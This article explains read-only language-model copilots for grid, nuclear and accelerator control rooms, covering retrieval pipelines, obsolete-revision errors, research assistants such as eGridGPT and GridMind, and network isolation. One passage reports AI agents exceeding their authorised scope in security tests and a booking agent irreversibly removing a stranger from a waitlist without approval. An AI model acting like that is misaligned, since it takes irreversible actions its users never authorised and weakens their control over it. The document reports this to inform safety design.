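# Read-only language-model copilots for control-room operators: where they help and where they mislead

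## What is a read-only operator copilot?

A read-only operator copilot is a software assistant for the people who run power grids, nuclear plants, refineries and similar installations. It runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. An operator types a question in ordinary language, and the copilot replies with a document, an answer, an explanation of plant measurements or a suggested course of action. "Read-only" means the copilot can read documents or plant data but has no technical means of changing a setpoint, a device or a control program, which only a person at the controls can do.

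### The control room

Three people may be enough to run the high-voltage grid of a mid-sized American transmission company: a lead operator, a second operator and a shift supervisor. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic et al., 2024) describes how such a crew works. A wallboard shows the network as one large diagram. At the desks, the control system (SCADA, for supervisory control and data acquisition) displays thousands of field measurements that arrive every few seconds, and it sends commands to remote switches. An energy management system adds calculations, the most important of which is contingency analysis. It removes each line, transformer and generator in turn from a model of the grid and computes what would happen to the rest. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the grid's reliability rules, requires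 an assessment every 30 minutes, but most utilities run one every five.

In an example from Anderson and colleagues, set on a synthetic network, one of three parallel lines is out of service and the other two each carry about 70% of their limit. An experienced operator can see without a computer that losing one more line would load the last to roughly 140% of its limit, and that it would then trip and might start a cascade of failures. The contingency analysis gives 134.8%, close enough to confirm the estimate. The operator then looks for a remedy in the written operating procedures, tests it against the current state of the grid, and submits it for approval to the reliability coordinator, which oversees the wider region. For the most dangerous kind of limit violation, the operator usually has to finish all of this within 15 minutes.

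A nuclear plant has a larger crew and far more documentation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a typical crew in its *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, which it uses to train inspectors. A shift manager is responsible for the whole plant, and a unit supervisor directs one reactor. Under the supervisor, two licensed operators work the control panels. The "operator at the controls" watches the panels and makes routine adjustments, and plants may restrict this person's phone and internet use to prevent distraction. The "balance of plant" operator runs tests and handles other tasks that would distract the operator at the controls. Unlicensed operators make rounds in the plant. A shift technical advisor, a post created after the Three Mile Island accident, advises the crew on reactor physics and thermodynamics when conditions turn abnormal. The advisor need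 not hold an operator's licence, although many do. Nuclear control rooms therefore already use advice from someone who does not operate the controls.

Hundreds of alarm tiles line the panels. When a measurement crosses its setpoint, a horn sounds and a tile flashes. Each alarm has an alarm response sheet, an approved document that gives the setpoint, the possible causes and the actions to take. American nuclear plants call it an annunciator response procedure. If the alarm is unexpected, the operator silences the horn, reports to the unit supervisor, takes any immediate action and checks that no second alarm has come in unnoticed. The operator then works through the sheet, which includes checking redundant instruments to see whether the alarm is genuine.

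In a serious upset such as a reactor trip, alarms arrive too fast for the crew to work through a sheet for each, so they suspend the formal response and follow the abnormal or emergency procedures. Since Three Mile Island, the emergency procedures have started from symptoms, so the crew can respond to what the instruments show, such as a falling water level, without first working out what broke. For other work, the rules for using procedures depend on the stakes. An operator doing a complex or rare job must have the procedure in hand, circle each step before reading it, and cross it out once it is done. For routine adjustments, the procedure only has to be nearby, and crews follow some administrative procedures from memory.

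Crews also check one another. In three-part communication, one person gives an order, the second repeats it, and the first confirms that the second understood. In a peer check, another qualified operator agrees to an action before it happens. A good peer check covers whether the person acting is on the right step and what to do if the equipment responds unexpectedly. In independent verification, a second operator confirms a valve position or a calculation separately from whoever did the original work. The NRC insists on these practices because, according to one analysis, human error caused three out of four significant events in the commercial nuclear industry between 1995 and 1999.

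### Why operators might want help

Control-room operators sometimes have too much to read. Operators at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, faced 3,712 alarms in nearly 12 hours before a fatal fire in September 2022, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. That is about 52 every ten minutes, and the worst ten minutes brought 281. People can respond to no more than ten in that time, according to an account of the investigation by AIHA (2024), an American association for occupational health. The Board found that the flood of alarms contributed to delays and errors. An assistant that sorted and explained the alarms might have helped. But the operators also had no procedure for dealing with liquid in the drum that overflowed, so a copilot would have had none to retrieve.

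Where the documents exist, finding the right page takes time. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) counted 1,926 pages in NERC's standards alone. Regional standards, technical manuals and each utility's own procedures bring the total to several thousand. The paper, written mostly by researchers at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, argues that operators fall back on experience and memory because their tools give them measurements without enough interpretation. It proposes an assistant of its own, so this is an advocate's description of the problem, though the page count is easy to verify.

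Experienced workers are also leaving the industry. The International Energy Agency (IEA) counts 1.7 nuclear workers approaching retirement for every young worker who enters, and 1.4 in grid roles, compared with 1.2 across the whole economy. It expects two of every three new energy hires between now and 2035 to replace people who retire. Control-room operators are a small part of the workforce these figures cover. A copilot could make old shift logs and procedures easier for newcomers to search, but it is less clear how much of a veteran's knowledge that would preserve. Written records probably contain little of what operators know about individual machines. Anderson and colleagues note that operators, unlike engineers, treat every piece of equipment as an individual, with its own sound, vibration and resistance in the crank handle.

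### What a language model does

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing by having it predict the next fragment of a word and adjusting its internal numbers to make the correct fragment more probable. Further training makes it more likely to continue a question with a useful answer. When an operator asks a question, the program computes a probability for every fragment that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete.

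The model usually picks its words partly by chance. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber-security agencies, explain in joint guidance on AI in industrial systems that engineers build in this randomness so that the same input does not always produce the same response. An operator who asks the same question twice may get different wording and occasionally a different answer. Engineers can reduce the randomness, which makes the output more consistent but no more accurate. The variation is a poor fit for control rooms. Anderson and colleagues describe grid operators as sceptical of new technology and as requiring "extreme consistency" from their tools.

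The same process produces false answers. Suppose an operator asks for the high-alarm level on a particular tank. The training text may contain alarm levels for thousands of tanks, and the model will give a high probability to a number that often follows such phrases, whether or not it belongs to this tank. The result is a hallucination, a plausible statement that is false or unsupported by the sources, and it reads as smoothly as a correct answer. Copilots commonly reduce the risk through retrieval-augmented generation, which searches the plant's own documents first and has the model answer from the passages found.

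CISA and ASD's ACSC conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. This conclusion leaves open what to do about a model that advises the person making those decisions.

### Where the copilot sits

Engineers usually describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which divides it into levels. Sensors and actuators are at level 0, and the controllers that regulate a single process or production line are at level 1. Level 2 holds the control system that operators watch. Level 3 holds site-wide systems such as the historian, a database of time-stamped plant measurements. Levels 4 and 5 are the office and business networks. According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, language models typically run at levels 4 and 5, sometimes using data exported from lower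 levels.

### Five levels of help

Copilots differ greatly in how much of an operator's work they help with. If an alarm sounded for high bearing temperature on a feedwater pump, for example, a copilot could help in five ways, each more ambitious than the last.

1. **Finding a document.** The copilot opens the alarm response sheet for that pump, and the operator reads the approved text. Its influence is limited to the choice of document. An outdated revision, or the sheet for the neighbouring pump, could still mislead, but the title and revision number are there on the page for the operator to check.

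2. **Answering from documents.** The operator asks at what temperature the pump must stop, and the copilot replies in a sentence or two. The operator is now reading the model's wording in place of the approved text. If the sheet sets one limit for normal running and a different one for start-up, and the answer leaves out the distinction, the operator may act on the wrong number. The copilot begins to shape the decision here, by selecting which facts and conditions the operator sees.

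3. **Explaining live data.** The copilot reads recent measurements and reports that the temperature began to climb just after the oil flow dropped, which points to a blocked filter. This is a diagnosis. It steers which instruments the operator looks at next and which procedure seems to apply.

4. **Recommending an action.** The copilot advises starting the standby pump and then stopping the hot one. The operator's task has changed from working out what to do to accepting or rejecting a proposal.

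5. **Acting.** The copilot starts the standby pump itself. It needs a path to the controls, so it is no longer read-only.

A read-only copilot can offer any of the first four kinds of help, so the label is less informative than it sounds. A search tool for manuals and a system that tells the crew which pump to stop are both read-only.

The eGridGPT design reaches the recommending level. Choi and colleagues envisage a system that analyses procedures, suggests actions, tests them on a digital twin (a computer replica of the grid) and recommends the best one. A human operator makes the final decision, because eGridGPT is not legally accountable and cannot carry out its own suggestions. *Digital Twin + AI*, a slide presentation from the same month by Choi, Jain and Zhang (2024), breaks a control-room decision into steps: data, context, expected operation, contingency analysis, recommendation,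 action and verification. It places the decision at the action step and reserves it for certified operators, but an assistant of the kind it proposes could have supplied most of the earlier steps.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguish four stages at which a machine can take over work from a person: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. Finding a document is acquiring information. Answering from documents also begins with acquiring information, but it includes analysis once the copilot summarises or combines passages. Explaining live data is analysis, recommending is choosing an action, and acting is carrying it out. A read-only restriction therefore blocks automation of the last stage and leaves the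 other three open. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so an operator with a copilot may check the plant differently than before.

The four stages are a convenient way to sort machines, but they may not describe how operators think. In an exchange with Kaber, another researcher in the field, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models of this type may not describe operator behaviour in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can differ from what happens in practice. Research on grid operators gives some support for this view. Anderson and colleagues draw on the recognition-primed decision model, which the psychologist Gary Klein first developed by studying firefighters. In this model, experts rarely compare several options. They recognise a situation as similar to an earlier one, think of a single response, imagine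 carrying it out and go ahead if it seems to work.

If that is right, explaining and recommending are less distinct than the four stages suggest. An operator who accepts that the oil filter is blocked already has a response in mind, so a copilot that offers only the diagnosis has still largely determined the action. A wrong diagnosis could then lead the operator to take the wrong action on the pump, even with every access restriction working as designed. The central question about read-only copilots is whether their advice is safe enough to use, which depends on how often it is wrong and how often the operator notices in time.

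## How does a copilot turn an operator's question into an answer?

Retrieval-augmented generation runs several programs in sequence, and the language model is one of the last. If the search software picks the wrong page, the model will usually still write a fluent answer from that page.

In this invented example, feedwater pump B, which supplies water to a steam generator, is vibrating at 9.4 mm/s. An operator asks the copilot whether the pump must trip (stop). The trip limit is 9 mm/s in the current alarm response sheet, revision 7, but was 11 mm/s in revision 6. Both sheets are still in the document archive. The pump must trip, but a copilot that reads revision 6 will answer that it doesn't need to.

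APS-RAG, a system with most of the steps below, runs at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility built around an electron accelerator near Chicago. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. It draws on nine sources, including the shift logbook, controlled procedures, some 17,000 maintenance requests, staff chat messages and the archive of machine measurements.

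### Preparing the documents

A scanned page is a picture, so a program first has to convert it to text by optical character recognition. The program can miss a faint decimal point and turn 9.0 into 90, and the later steps will not catch the error because they work from the converted text. APS-RAG uses character recognition to recover conversations from screenshots of staff chats.

Another program then cuts each document into passages, called chunks, because a whole manual covers too many subjects to match one question well. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) used chunks of 512 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 380 words. Neighbouring chunks shared 50 tokens so that a short sentence at the boundary would stay whole in at least one of them.

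Splitting a document into chunks can separate a number from the context needed to interpret it. One chunk might contain "trip at 9 mm/s" while the pump's name appears only on the title page. Sainju and colleagues therefore put a short header with the file number, title and date on every chunk. Their system searches the small chunks but gives the model the larger record around them. For a procedure, the model is then more likely to receive a condition such as "during start-up only" from the next paragraph.

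The chunks also need labels that a program can filter on. For an alarm response sheet, useful labels are the unit, the piece of equipment, the revision number and whether that revision is in force. *Integration of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge Access* (2026), a plan for the ELBE accelerator in Germany, includes filters for subsystem and time range. Labels can come from the plant's document-control system or from a language model that reads the first pages, as in VersionRAG. The document-control system is safer because it records which revision is in force.

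Labels go out of date when documents change. APS-RAG checks its document sources once a day, re-indexes changed records and removes deleted ones. A plant copilot on that schedule could keep quoting revision 6 for most of a day after revision 7 took effect.

### Searching by word and by meaning

Most systems search in two ways. One is keyword search, which looks for the question's words in each chunk. The usual formula, BM25, gives rare words more weight than common ones, gives less credit for each repetition of a word, and corrects for chunk length. Keyword search is good at finding exact identifiers. An accelerator operator who asks about the signal S-DCCT:CurrentM needs that signal and no other, and keyword search will find the string.

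Vector search looks for similar meaning. An embedding model, a smaller relative of the language model, converts each chunk into a list of numbers called a vector. In APS-RAG the list has 1,024 numbers. Its training places texts with similar meanings in similar directions, so an operator who types "shaking" can find a sheet headed "high vibration". The program converts the question in the same way and measures the angle between the question's vector q and each chunk's vector d:

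cosine similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the bottom line, the product of their lengths, means that only direction counts. For example, q = (3, 4) and d = (4, 3) give (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A value of 1 means the vectors have the same direction, and a value near 0 means the texts have little in common.

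Vector search has trouble telling nearly identical documents apart. Revisions 6 and 7 of the pump B sheet may differ by a single number, and the sheet for pump A may differ by a single letter, so their vectors will be almost the same. Huwiler and colleagues demonstrate this using the manual for Node.js, a programming tool. A question about version 15.14.0 also retrieved passages from versions 14.21.3 and 16.20.2, which described the same function differently.

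APS-RAG also rewrites the question before it searches. It expands acronyms, adds synonyms, works out any date range and generates five paraphrases. This helps when an operator's shorthand differs from the documents' wording, but if it expands an acronym wrongly, every paraphrase would refer to the wrong equipment.

### Merging the rankings

The two searches score chunks on different scales, so adding their scores together would make little sense. A common solution is to discard the scores and keep only the rankings. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, proposed the formula that most such systems use:

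score = sum of 1 / (60 + rank)

The sum runs over the searches that found the chunk. In the illustrative case, suppose that revision 6 repeats the words "pump B" and "vibration" more often than revision 7 does, and so comes first in the keyword search. The merged ranking could look like this:

| Document | Keyword rank | Vector rank | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump B, revision 6 (obsolete) | 1 | 2 | 1/61 + 1/62 = 0.03252 |
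| Pump B, revision 7 (current) | 3 | 1 | 1/63 + 1/61 = 0.03227 |
| Pump A, current sheet | 2 | 3 | 1/62 + 1/63 = 0.03200 |

The obsolete sheet ranks first by less than 1%. If the copilot passes only the top document to the model, the model will compare 9.4 with 11 and answer that the pump can keep running.

Changing the constant would not help. Revisions 6 and 7 each rank first once, but revision 6 also ranks second and revision 7 only third, so revision 6 wins whatever the constant. The constant keeps one outlier search from dominating the result. Cormack and colleagues tried values from 0 to 500 and found that 60 was close to the best, but the choice was not critical.

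Giving the vector search more weight could reverse the order, but it would need almost twice the weight of the keyword search. Sainju and colleagues vary the weights by type of question, setting them by hand from operating experience. For factual questions, they give the keyword search 0.5, the vector search 0.3, and a third search, through a graph of linked records, 0.2. Those weights would widen the obsolete sheet's lead.

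Many systems then rerank the best candidates with a cross-encoder, a model that reads the question and one chunk together and scores how well they match. This is slower than comparing precomputed vectors, so APS-RAG does it only for the top 50. When Sainju and colleagues removed the cross-encoder from APS-RAG and had the language model judge relevance instead, the share of essential facts in the answers fell by 32.8%. But a cross-encoder would probably not fix the pump B answer, since both revisions are highly relevant to the question.

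Filtering the chunks before searching solves the problem. The program keeps only those labelled both "pump B" and "in force". Revision 7 is then the only sheet left, so it ranks first in both searches and scores 0.03279. Huwiler and colleagues measured the benefit of filtering on 20 questions about particular versions of software documents. Ordinary retrieval answered 55% correctly, and their version-aware system answered all of them correctly. The sample was small and included no plant documents, but near-identical revisions cause the same difficulty in both settings.

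The filter depends on correct labels, so if a clerk has left revision 7 marked as a draft, it will hide the correct sheet. VersionRAG also uses a language model to work out which document and version the user means, and the model classified 92% of questions correctly. In a control room it would be simpler to apply the "in force" filter to every question unless the operator asks for an old revision, for example to investigate a past event.

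### Writing, citing and abstaining

The program assembles a prompt from the retrieved passages, the operator's question and standing instructions, such as to answer only from the passages. The language model continues this text with an answer. The instruction to use only the passages makes unsupported statements less likely but cannot rule them out, because the model still produces each word by probability. *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (2026), which tests retrieval of repair procedures for large industrial systems, treats retrieval and writing as separate sources of error. The model may turn the retrieved passages into clearer instructions, but it may also introduce errors, even when the prompt contains the correct revision of the procedure.

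Citations let the operator check an answer against its source. Sainju and colleagues keep each record's original identifier throughout the process, so a citation links to the original logbook entry or procedure. Following the link quickly exposes an invented limit but may not expose an obsolete one. In the pump B case, a copilot without a filter would cite revision 6, and an operator who opened the link would find the quoted limit of 11 mm/s and keep the pump running. Control-room citations should therefore show the revision number and whether that revision is in force.

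Abstention is the last step. A copilot should decline to answer when its sources do not settle the question, and designers have several ways to bring this about. They can instruct the model to decline, set a minimum search score, or have a program grade the draft before the operator sees it. In its slower "Thinking" mode, APS-RAG grades each draft with this formula:

s = 0.4ρ + 0.3g + 0.3c − 0.05n

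Here ρ is the relevance of the retrieved passages, g is how well they support the draft, c is the draft's completeness, and n is the number of items named in the draft that the program cannot find in its graph of the facility. A draft with ρ = 0.9, g = 0.5, c = 0.8 and n = 2 would score 0.36 + 0.15 + 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.65. If the score falls below a threshold, the system searches again more broadly, up to twice. As a precaution, a plant copilot could decline to answer if the score is still too low after the last retry.

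A grade of this kind measures how well the answer fits the passages, so a wrong answer drawn from revision 6 would still get a high score. To catch the error, the program would need a different test, such as checking whether two retrieved sheets give different limits for the same equipment. If they do, it could abstain and show the operator both numbers, which is slower than giving a direct answer but much safer than giving the wrong one.

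### Adding live values and calculations

The operator of pump B may not want to type in the vibration reading, so the copilot needs access to the historian to fetch it. Splitting the historian into chunks would be pointless because its contents change every few seconds. APS-RAG instead requests measurements when a question needs them, using the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to other software.

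A copilot gets plant data through function calls. Its designers give the model a list of functions it may use, with the inputs each one needs. To answer a question, the model first writes a structured request, such as "read the vibration of pump B over the last ten minutes". An ordinary program checks the request, reads the historian, and adds the result to the prompt. The historian it reads is often a copy that receives plant data through a one-way link. For pump B, the result might be 9.4 mm/s, with a time and a flag showing that the instrument is working properly. The model then writes its answer with this measurement in its prompt.

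The number now comes from an instrument, but the model still selects which one. If it requests data from the sensor at the motor end of the shaft when the limit applies to the pump end, it will report a real reading that does not answer the question. The answer should therefore show the sensor's name and the time of the reading beside the value.

Ordinary code should also do the calculations. Choi (2025), *AVEVA PI System + AI*, a presentation on connecting an assistant to the widely used PI historian, includes an example answer about a transmission path that carries 2,453 MW and is rated for 3,675 MW. The answer says the flow can increase "to 1,224 MW", but it should say "by", and the difference is 1,222 MW. The model or whoever prepared the slide may have made these errors, but code would have subtracted correctly every time. Code can handle the comparison of 9.4 with 9 just as easily.

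A copilot handles harder calculations the same way. Predicting what happens to a grid when a line fails requires solving a large set of equations for voltages and power flows. A language model can't reliably do this in prose, but it can turn "what if we lose line 6?" into a request for a solver and then explain the result. Published designs differ mainly in what else they leave to the model.

### eGridGPT and SEA-IT: the model proposes, a simulator checks

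eGridGPT, the grid assistant from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL, now the National Laboratory of the Rockies), leaves the model a lot to do. Choi and colleagues set out a workflow of eleven steps. The operator asks a question while live measurements and contingency results stream in. The model drafts possible remedies, which the operator does not yet see. The digital twin simulates them, and only the most viable go forward. The operator can then add complications, such as a failed communication link, and the twin runs again. Another filter removes any remedy that could itself cause a serious outage, and the operator chooses from what is left.

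The language model proposes remedies, and the simulator rejects the bad ones. This makes sense because a simulator can test a proposal far more reliably than a language model can. But the simulator cannot add a good remedy that the model missed. It also tests remedies against its own copy of the grid, so a dangerous remedy could pass if that copy shows a line in service that is actually out.

The term "digital twin" can also mislead. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) use it only for a replica that exchanges data with the plant automatically in both directions. They call a replica that only receives data a digital shadow. Their system, which they have tested in simulation, needs the two-way connection because it is designed to carry out corrective actions on a process plant. A read-only copilot doesn't act on the plant, so it needs only a digital shadow.

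Choi and colleagues demonstrate much less than the full workflow. Grid operators and planners keep separate models of the same network, often with different names for the same equipment, and staff can spend weeks matching them. A small open language model, Mistral 7B, generated matches within a minute. A simulation built on those matches came close to the operators' own model for one event. The method could save much tedious work, but the demonstration does not test whether the assistant can recommend a remedy.

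A later report, *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), adds an orchestrator, which decides which grid tool to run next. The orchestrator can write a short Python program to fetch files and start a stability study, then write another to look for a remedy if the study predicts cascading outages. This is more flexible than a fixed list of functions but harder to check, because a faulty program could run the wrong study without any sign of trouble.

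The same report proposes using a language model to help with floods of alarms. It estimates that transmission operators in Texas could have faced more than 100,000 alarms a day during the winter storm of February 2021, compared with about 1,000 on an average day. The laboratory's SCADA Enhanced Alarm Intelligence Tool (SEA-IT) applies this idea. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) describes it as a language model connected to an alarm database, operating instructions and a set of tools. In a mock exchange, an operator asks SEA-IT to check the alarms and run simulations. It replies that a generation shortage may be developing, gives its reasons and brings up the relevant NERC procedure.

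The exchange also includes yes-or-no prompts to restart a data link, re-run a power-flow study, and redispatch generation. Re-running a study changes nothing outside the computer, but redispatching changes the output of power stations. If typing "Y" redispatches generation, SEA-IT is no longer read-only, even though a person approves each action. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, June 2026) showed a SEA-IT dashboard with an AI model running on local computers, but gave no test results.

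A similar alarm tool, aLLarMa from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), is also at an early stage. Slides from EPRI (2026) show it explaining the alarms of a single substation, with longer explanations for novices than for experts. The latest version also suggests basic actions.

### PRO-AID: physics finds the fault, the model explains it

Argonne National Laboratory's PRO-AID diagnoses faults without using the language model, by comparing sensor readings with the laws of physics. In a heat exchanger, for instance, the heat lost by the hot stream should equal the heat gained by the cold stream. PRO-AID subtracts one from the other and treats the difference, called a residual, as a symptom. In a healthy system, residuals stay near zero. Each equation involves particular sensors and components, so a fault changes some residuals but not others, and the pattern can identify the fault.

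Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024), in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, connected PRO-AID to GPT-4 and tested them on a loop that purifies liquid sodium. Staff added a false 10 °C to the reading of one thermocouple, TC 117. About a minute later, five residuals that all depended on TC 117 moved away from zero. One of the five did not depend on another thermocouple, TC 114, so a fault there should have left that residual at zero. PRO-AID reached a single diagnosis, a faulty TC 117, and GPT-4 put the diagnosis and the reasons for it into words.

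A program called the symbolic engine sits between the two. It stores a graph of which sensors, components, faults and residuals depend on one another, and it selects what GPT-4 receives. The version of GPT-4 in the experiment could take in only about 12 pages of text, so the engine had to limit what it passed on. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* quotes Argonne's press release as claiming that the engine "constrains the output space" and so eliminates hallucinations. The paper also describes the output as constrained, but the mechanism it describes controls the input, so GPT-4 can still write a false sentence about a fault after receiving accurate material about it.

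In one of the paper's examples, a user asked about TC 119, a healthy thermocouple, and the engine gave GPT-4 statistics on its recent readings. GPT-4 wrote that the average was rising and the readings were becoming less consistent, then concluded that the sensor was operating normally. The conclusion was right, but an operator could easily read the evidence as a sign of a fault. Here GPT-4 had to interpret data as well as translate a finished diagnosis, and its explanation was less convincing.

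Dave and colleagues demonstrated the system on one deliberate sensor fault in a real facility, where PRO-AID worked with readings from physical equipment. They did not measure whether the explanations helped operators find faults faster or more accurately. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) takes a related approach to a nuclear plant's auxiliary feedwater system, combining a language model with a graph of how the system's parts support its functions.

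### GridMind: the model plans, solvers calculate

*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025), also from Argonne, uses a language model to organise calculations. The model can call a short list of functions. One finds the cheapest generator outputs that respect the grid's limits, another changes a load in the simulated network and solves it again, and another runs a contingency analysis. The model selects the functions, fills in their inputs and writes up the results. A conventional solver, PandaPower, does the mathematics, and the program stores the solver's results in named fields so that a reader can trace each number.

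Jin and colleagues tested six language models on standard practice networks, with no operators or connection to a real grid. On the network with 118 nodes, every model solved the generator-cost problem in every run. The models agreed less on contingency analysis, because there they also judge which outages matter most. Five of the six listed the same five critical lines and a worst overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini's list differed by one line, and it reported a worst overload of 165%. Either the other five missed a worse outage or GPT-5 Mini's analysis differed in some way, and the paper gives no reference answer to show which.

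Argonne National Laboratory's feature story about the project, *GridMind*, quotes Kim as saying that all numerical results and recommendations come from trusted tools and "are verified before they're shared with the user". A sample run in the paper seems inconsistent with this. The simulated network had a load of 4,242 MW, but the reported generation was only 3,868 MW. Generation has to cover the load plus losses, so nearly 9% of the supply was missing. The solver still reported that it had found a solution. The model's answer pointed out the gap and suggested possible causes, but the system went on to a full contingency analysis without resolving it.

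That analysis found no overloaded lines in any of 186 outages, and the highest loading among the outages it examined in detail was about 4.5%. The paper's results table for the same network, with the same critical elements, gives a worst overload of 137%. Both figures supposedly come from the solver. An operator who saw only the sample run would conclude that the lines had ample spare capacity. A solver makes the arithmetic dependable, but it does not check whether someone has set up the right problem.

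A copilot can also run checks after the model has written its answer. *Grid-Mind* (2026), a separate project with nearly the same name, studies whether new equipment can safely connect to a grid. It uses solvers to calculate quantities, then checks the written answer against their results. It passed 49 of its developers' 56 test scenarios in its latest published run.

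## What does read-only access prevent, and what does it leave open?

People use "read-only" for three arrangements. The developers may tell the model not to act, the copilot's software may have no permission to write to the plant's systems, or the network may have no path from the copilot back to the controllers. Only the last two would block the model if it tried to act.

### An instruction, a permission or a missing path

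*PVDetector* (2026), a study of attacks on language-model assistants, includes the standing instructions for LineMonitor, an assistant for factory production lines. The instructions describe its purpose as "read-only operational intelligence" and require it to mark every diagnosis as needing an engineer's verification. They are part of the same prompt as everything else, so if LineMonitor's account on the control system had write permission, only the wording of the prompt would keep it from changing a setpoint.

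Instructions in a prompt are weak protection because a model has no built-in way to tell instructions from data. It only predicts the next token, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). Training can make a model more likely to follow its developers' instructions but can't guarantee it. In 2026 OpenAI, in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and Anthropic, in a disclosure that Anadolu Agency covered in July, both reported that their own agents had exceeded their authorised scope during security tests. Everyday assistants can do the same on a smaller scale. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes one that, while booking a gym class for its user, removed a stranger from the gym's waiting list without the user's approval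 and could not undo it.

A missing permission is a real barrier because ordinary software enforces it. If the copilot has no function for starting a pump, any request from the model to start one will have no effect. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant at the Advanced Photon Source that divides 60 tools among five specialist agents. The agent that moves motors can't call the tools that overwrite files. The paper calls this "safety-by-construction rather than safety-by-prompting".

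Permissions still depend on someone setting them correctly. An administrator might give the copilot an account that engineers also use for making changes. Or the copilot might have a tool that runs any code the model writes, and that code could open its own connection to the control system. Du and colleagues therefore want the system that receives a request to check it too, so that a script or a second agent can't get around the restriction.

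The strongest form of read-only access uses a data diode, a gateway that passes data in one direction only, from the plant network to a less secure one. A firewall does a similar job with software rules, which can contain mistakes and need regular updates. A diode's hardware makes traffic in the other direction physically impossible, or very nearly so, according to *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021). An attacker who took over the copilot completely could not send a command back through the diode. PUR-1, Purdue University's research reactor, has a diode in its network because regulations restrict the flow of information to and from the reactor's instruments and controls (*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*, 2026). However, a diode protects only the connection it sits on, so commands can still get in if a maintenance contractor has a separate two-way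 link from the same outside network.

### How old is the data?

Every way of separating the copilot from the plant makes its information somewhat less current. The simplest is to have a scheduled program export copies of procedures and manuals to the copilot's server, which needs no live connection to the equipment. Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues (2025), in *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup*, plan to do this for an assistant at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. They would build its search index from numbered snapshots of the documents, rebuild it periodically and show operators the version and timestamp of each passage. The copies can be out of date until the next export, which is acceptable for procedures that rarely change, but they can't show what pump B is doing now.

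The copilot can read current measurements from a copy of the historian outside the control network, so its queries don't compete with control traffic. The plant might update this copy every few seconds or only once an hour. An hourly copy is good enough for studying a slow rise in bearing temperature, but too old for deciding whether a pump must trip.

If the copy receives its data through a diode, the copilot can't send requests back to the plant. Industrial protocols normally require the receiver to acknowledge each message, so engineers install software on both sides of the diode to imitate the missing replies. The receiving side still can't request a lost message again or a measurement that the plant isn't already sending, which can matter a good deal in diagnosis. Du and colleagues describe an agent at the Advanced Photon Source that looked for the cause of a 60 Hz motion in the electron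 beam. The relevant signals change too fast to archive continuously, so the agent set up and fired a trigger to record them. Staff will now inspect one magnet power supply whose signal it found to be well above its peers'. A copilot behind a diode could not have collected that evidence. The agent wasn't strictly read-only, because it had to send a command to the recording equipment to read from it.

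The plant can also send summaries. A program on the plant's side, often called a broker, selects or condenses the data and puts the result on an intermediate server for the copilot to read. CISA and its partner agencies prefer brokered or one-way transfers to giving an AI system lasting access to the plant. The broker limits what can leak, but it also omits detail. Suppose it sends the average vibration of pump B every ten minutes. If the pump ran at 8.0 mm/s for nine minutes and 9.4 for the last one, the average is 8.14. That is below the limit of 9, so the copilot would report that the pump is within its limit when the pump should already have stopped.

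Any of these transfers can also stop without anyone noticing. The copy then keeps its last values, and a copilot could present an hour-old reading as current. Du and colleagues point out that an empty error log doesn't mean a system is working if the program that collects errors has failed. They want monitoring to check whether an assistant is still receiving data, not just whether it is running. A copilot could apply this idea by declining to answer questions about current conditions when its newest reading is older than a set limit.

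### Does read-only access make the advice safe?

The safety argument for read-only access is that the copilot has no direct physical effect and that a person has time to check its answer before anything happens. The first claim holds if the copilot lacks write permission or has no path for sending commands to the machine, and this protection is valuable. At the Advanced Light Source, an X-ray facility at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, one wrong magnet setting can lose the electron beam or damage hardware. Any interruption takes up at least 30 minutes and affects experiments at more than 40 stations, according to Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments*. A copilot that can't write to the machine can't cause such an interruption by itself.

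A read-only copilot can still cause harm through the operator. An operator who believes a wrong answer can issue commands that the copilot can't, and the control system will accept them as legitimate. A wrong answer can also cause harm when no command is given. If the copilot answers from pump B's obsolete sheet, for example, the operator does nothing and the pump is damaged. No access restriction could prevent this, because the harm comes from the operator's decision not to act.

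Read-only access also doesn't guarantee enough time to check the copilot's advice, because the time available depends on the process. A grid operator who has 15 minutes to deal with a dangerous overload has to do any checking within those 15 minutes. A copilot that finds the right procedure in ten seconds helps by leaving more time to check, but experiments give mixed evidence on whether people use the time that way.

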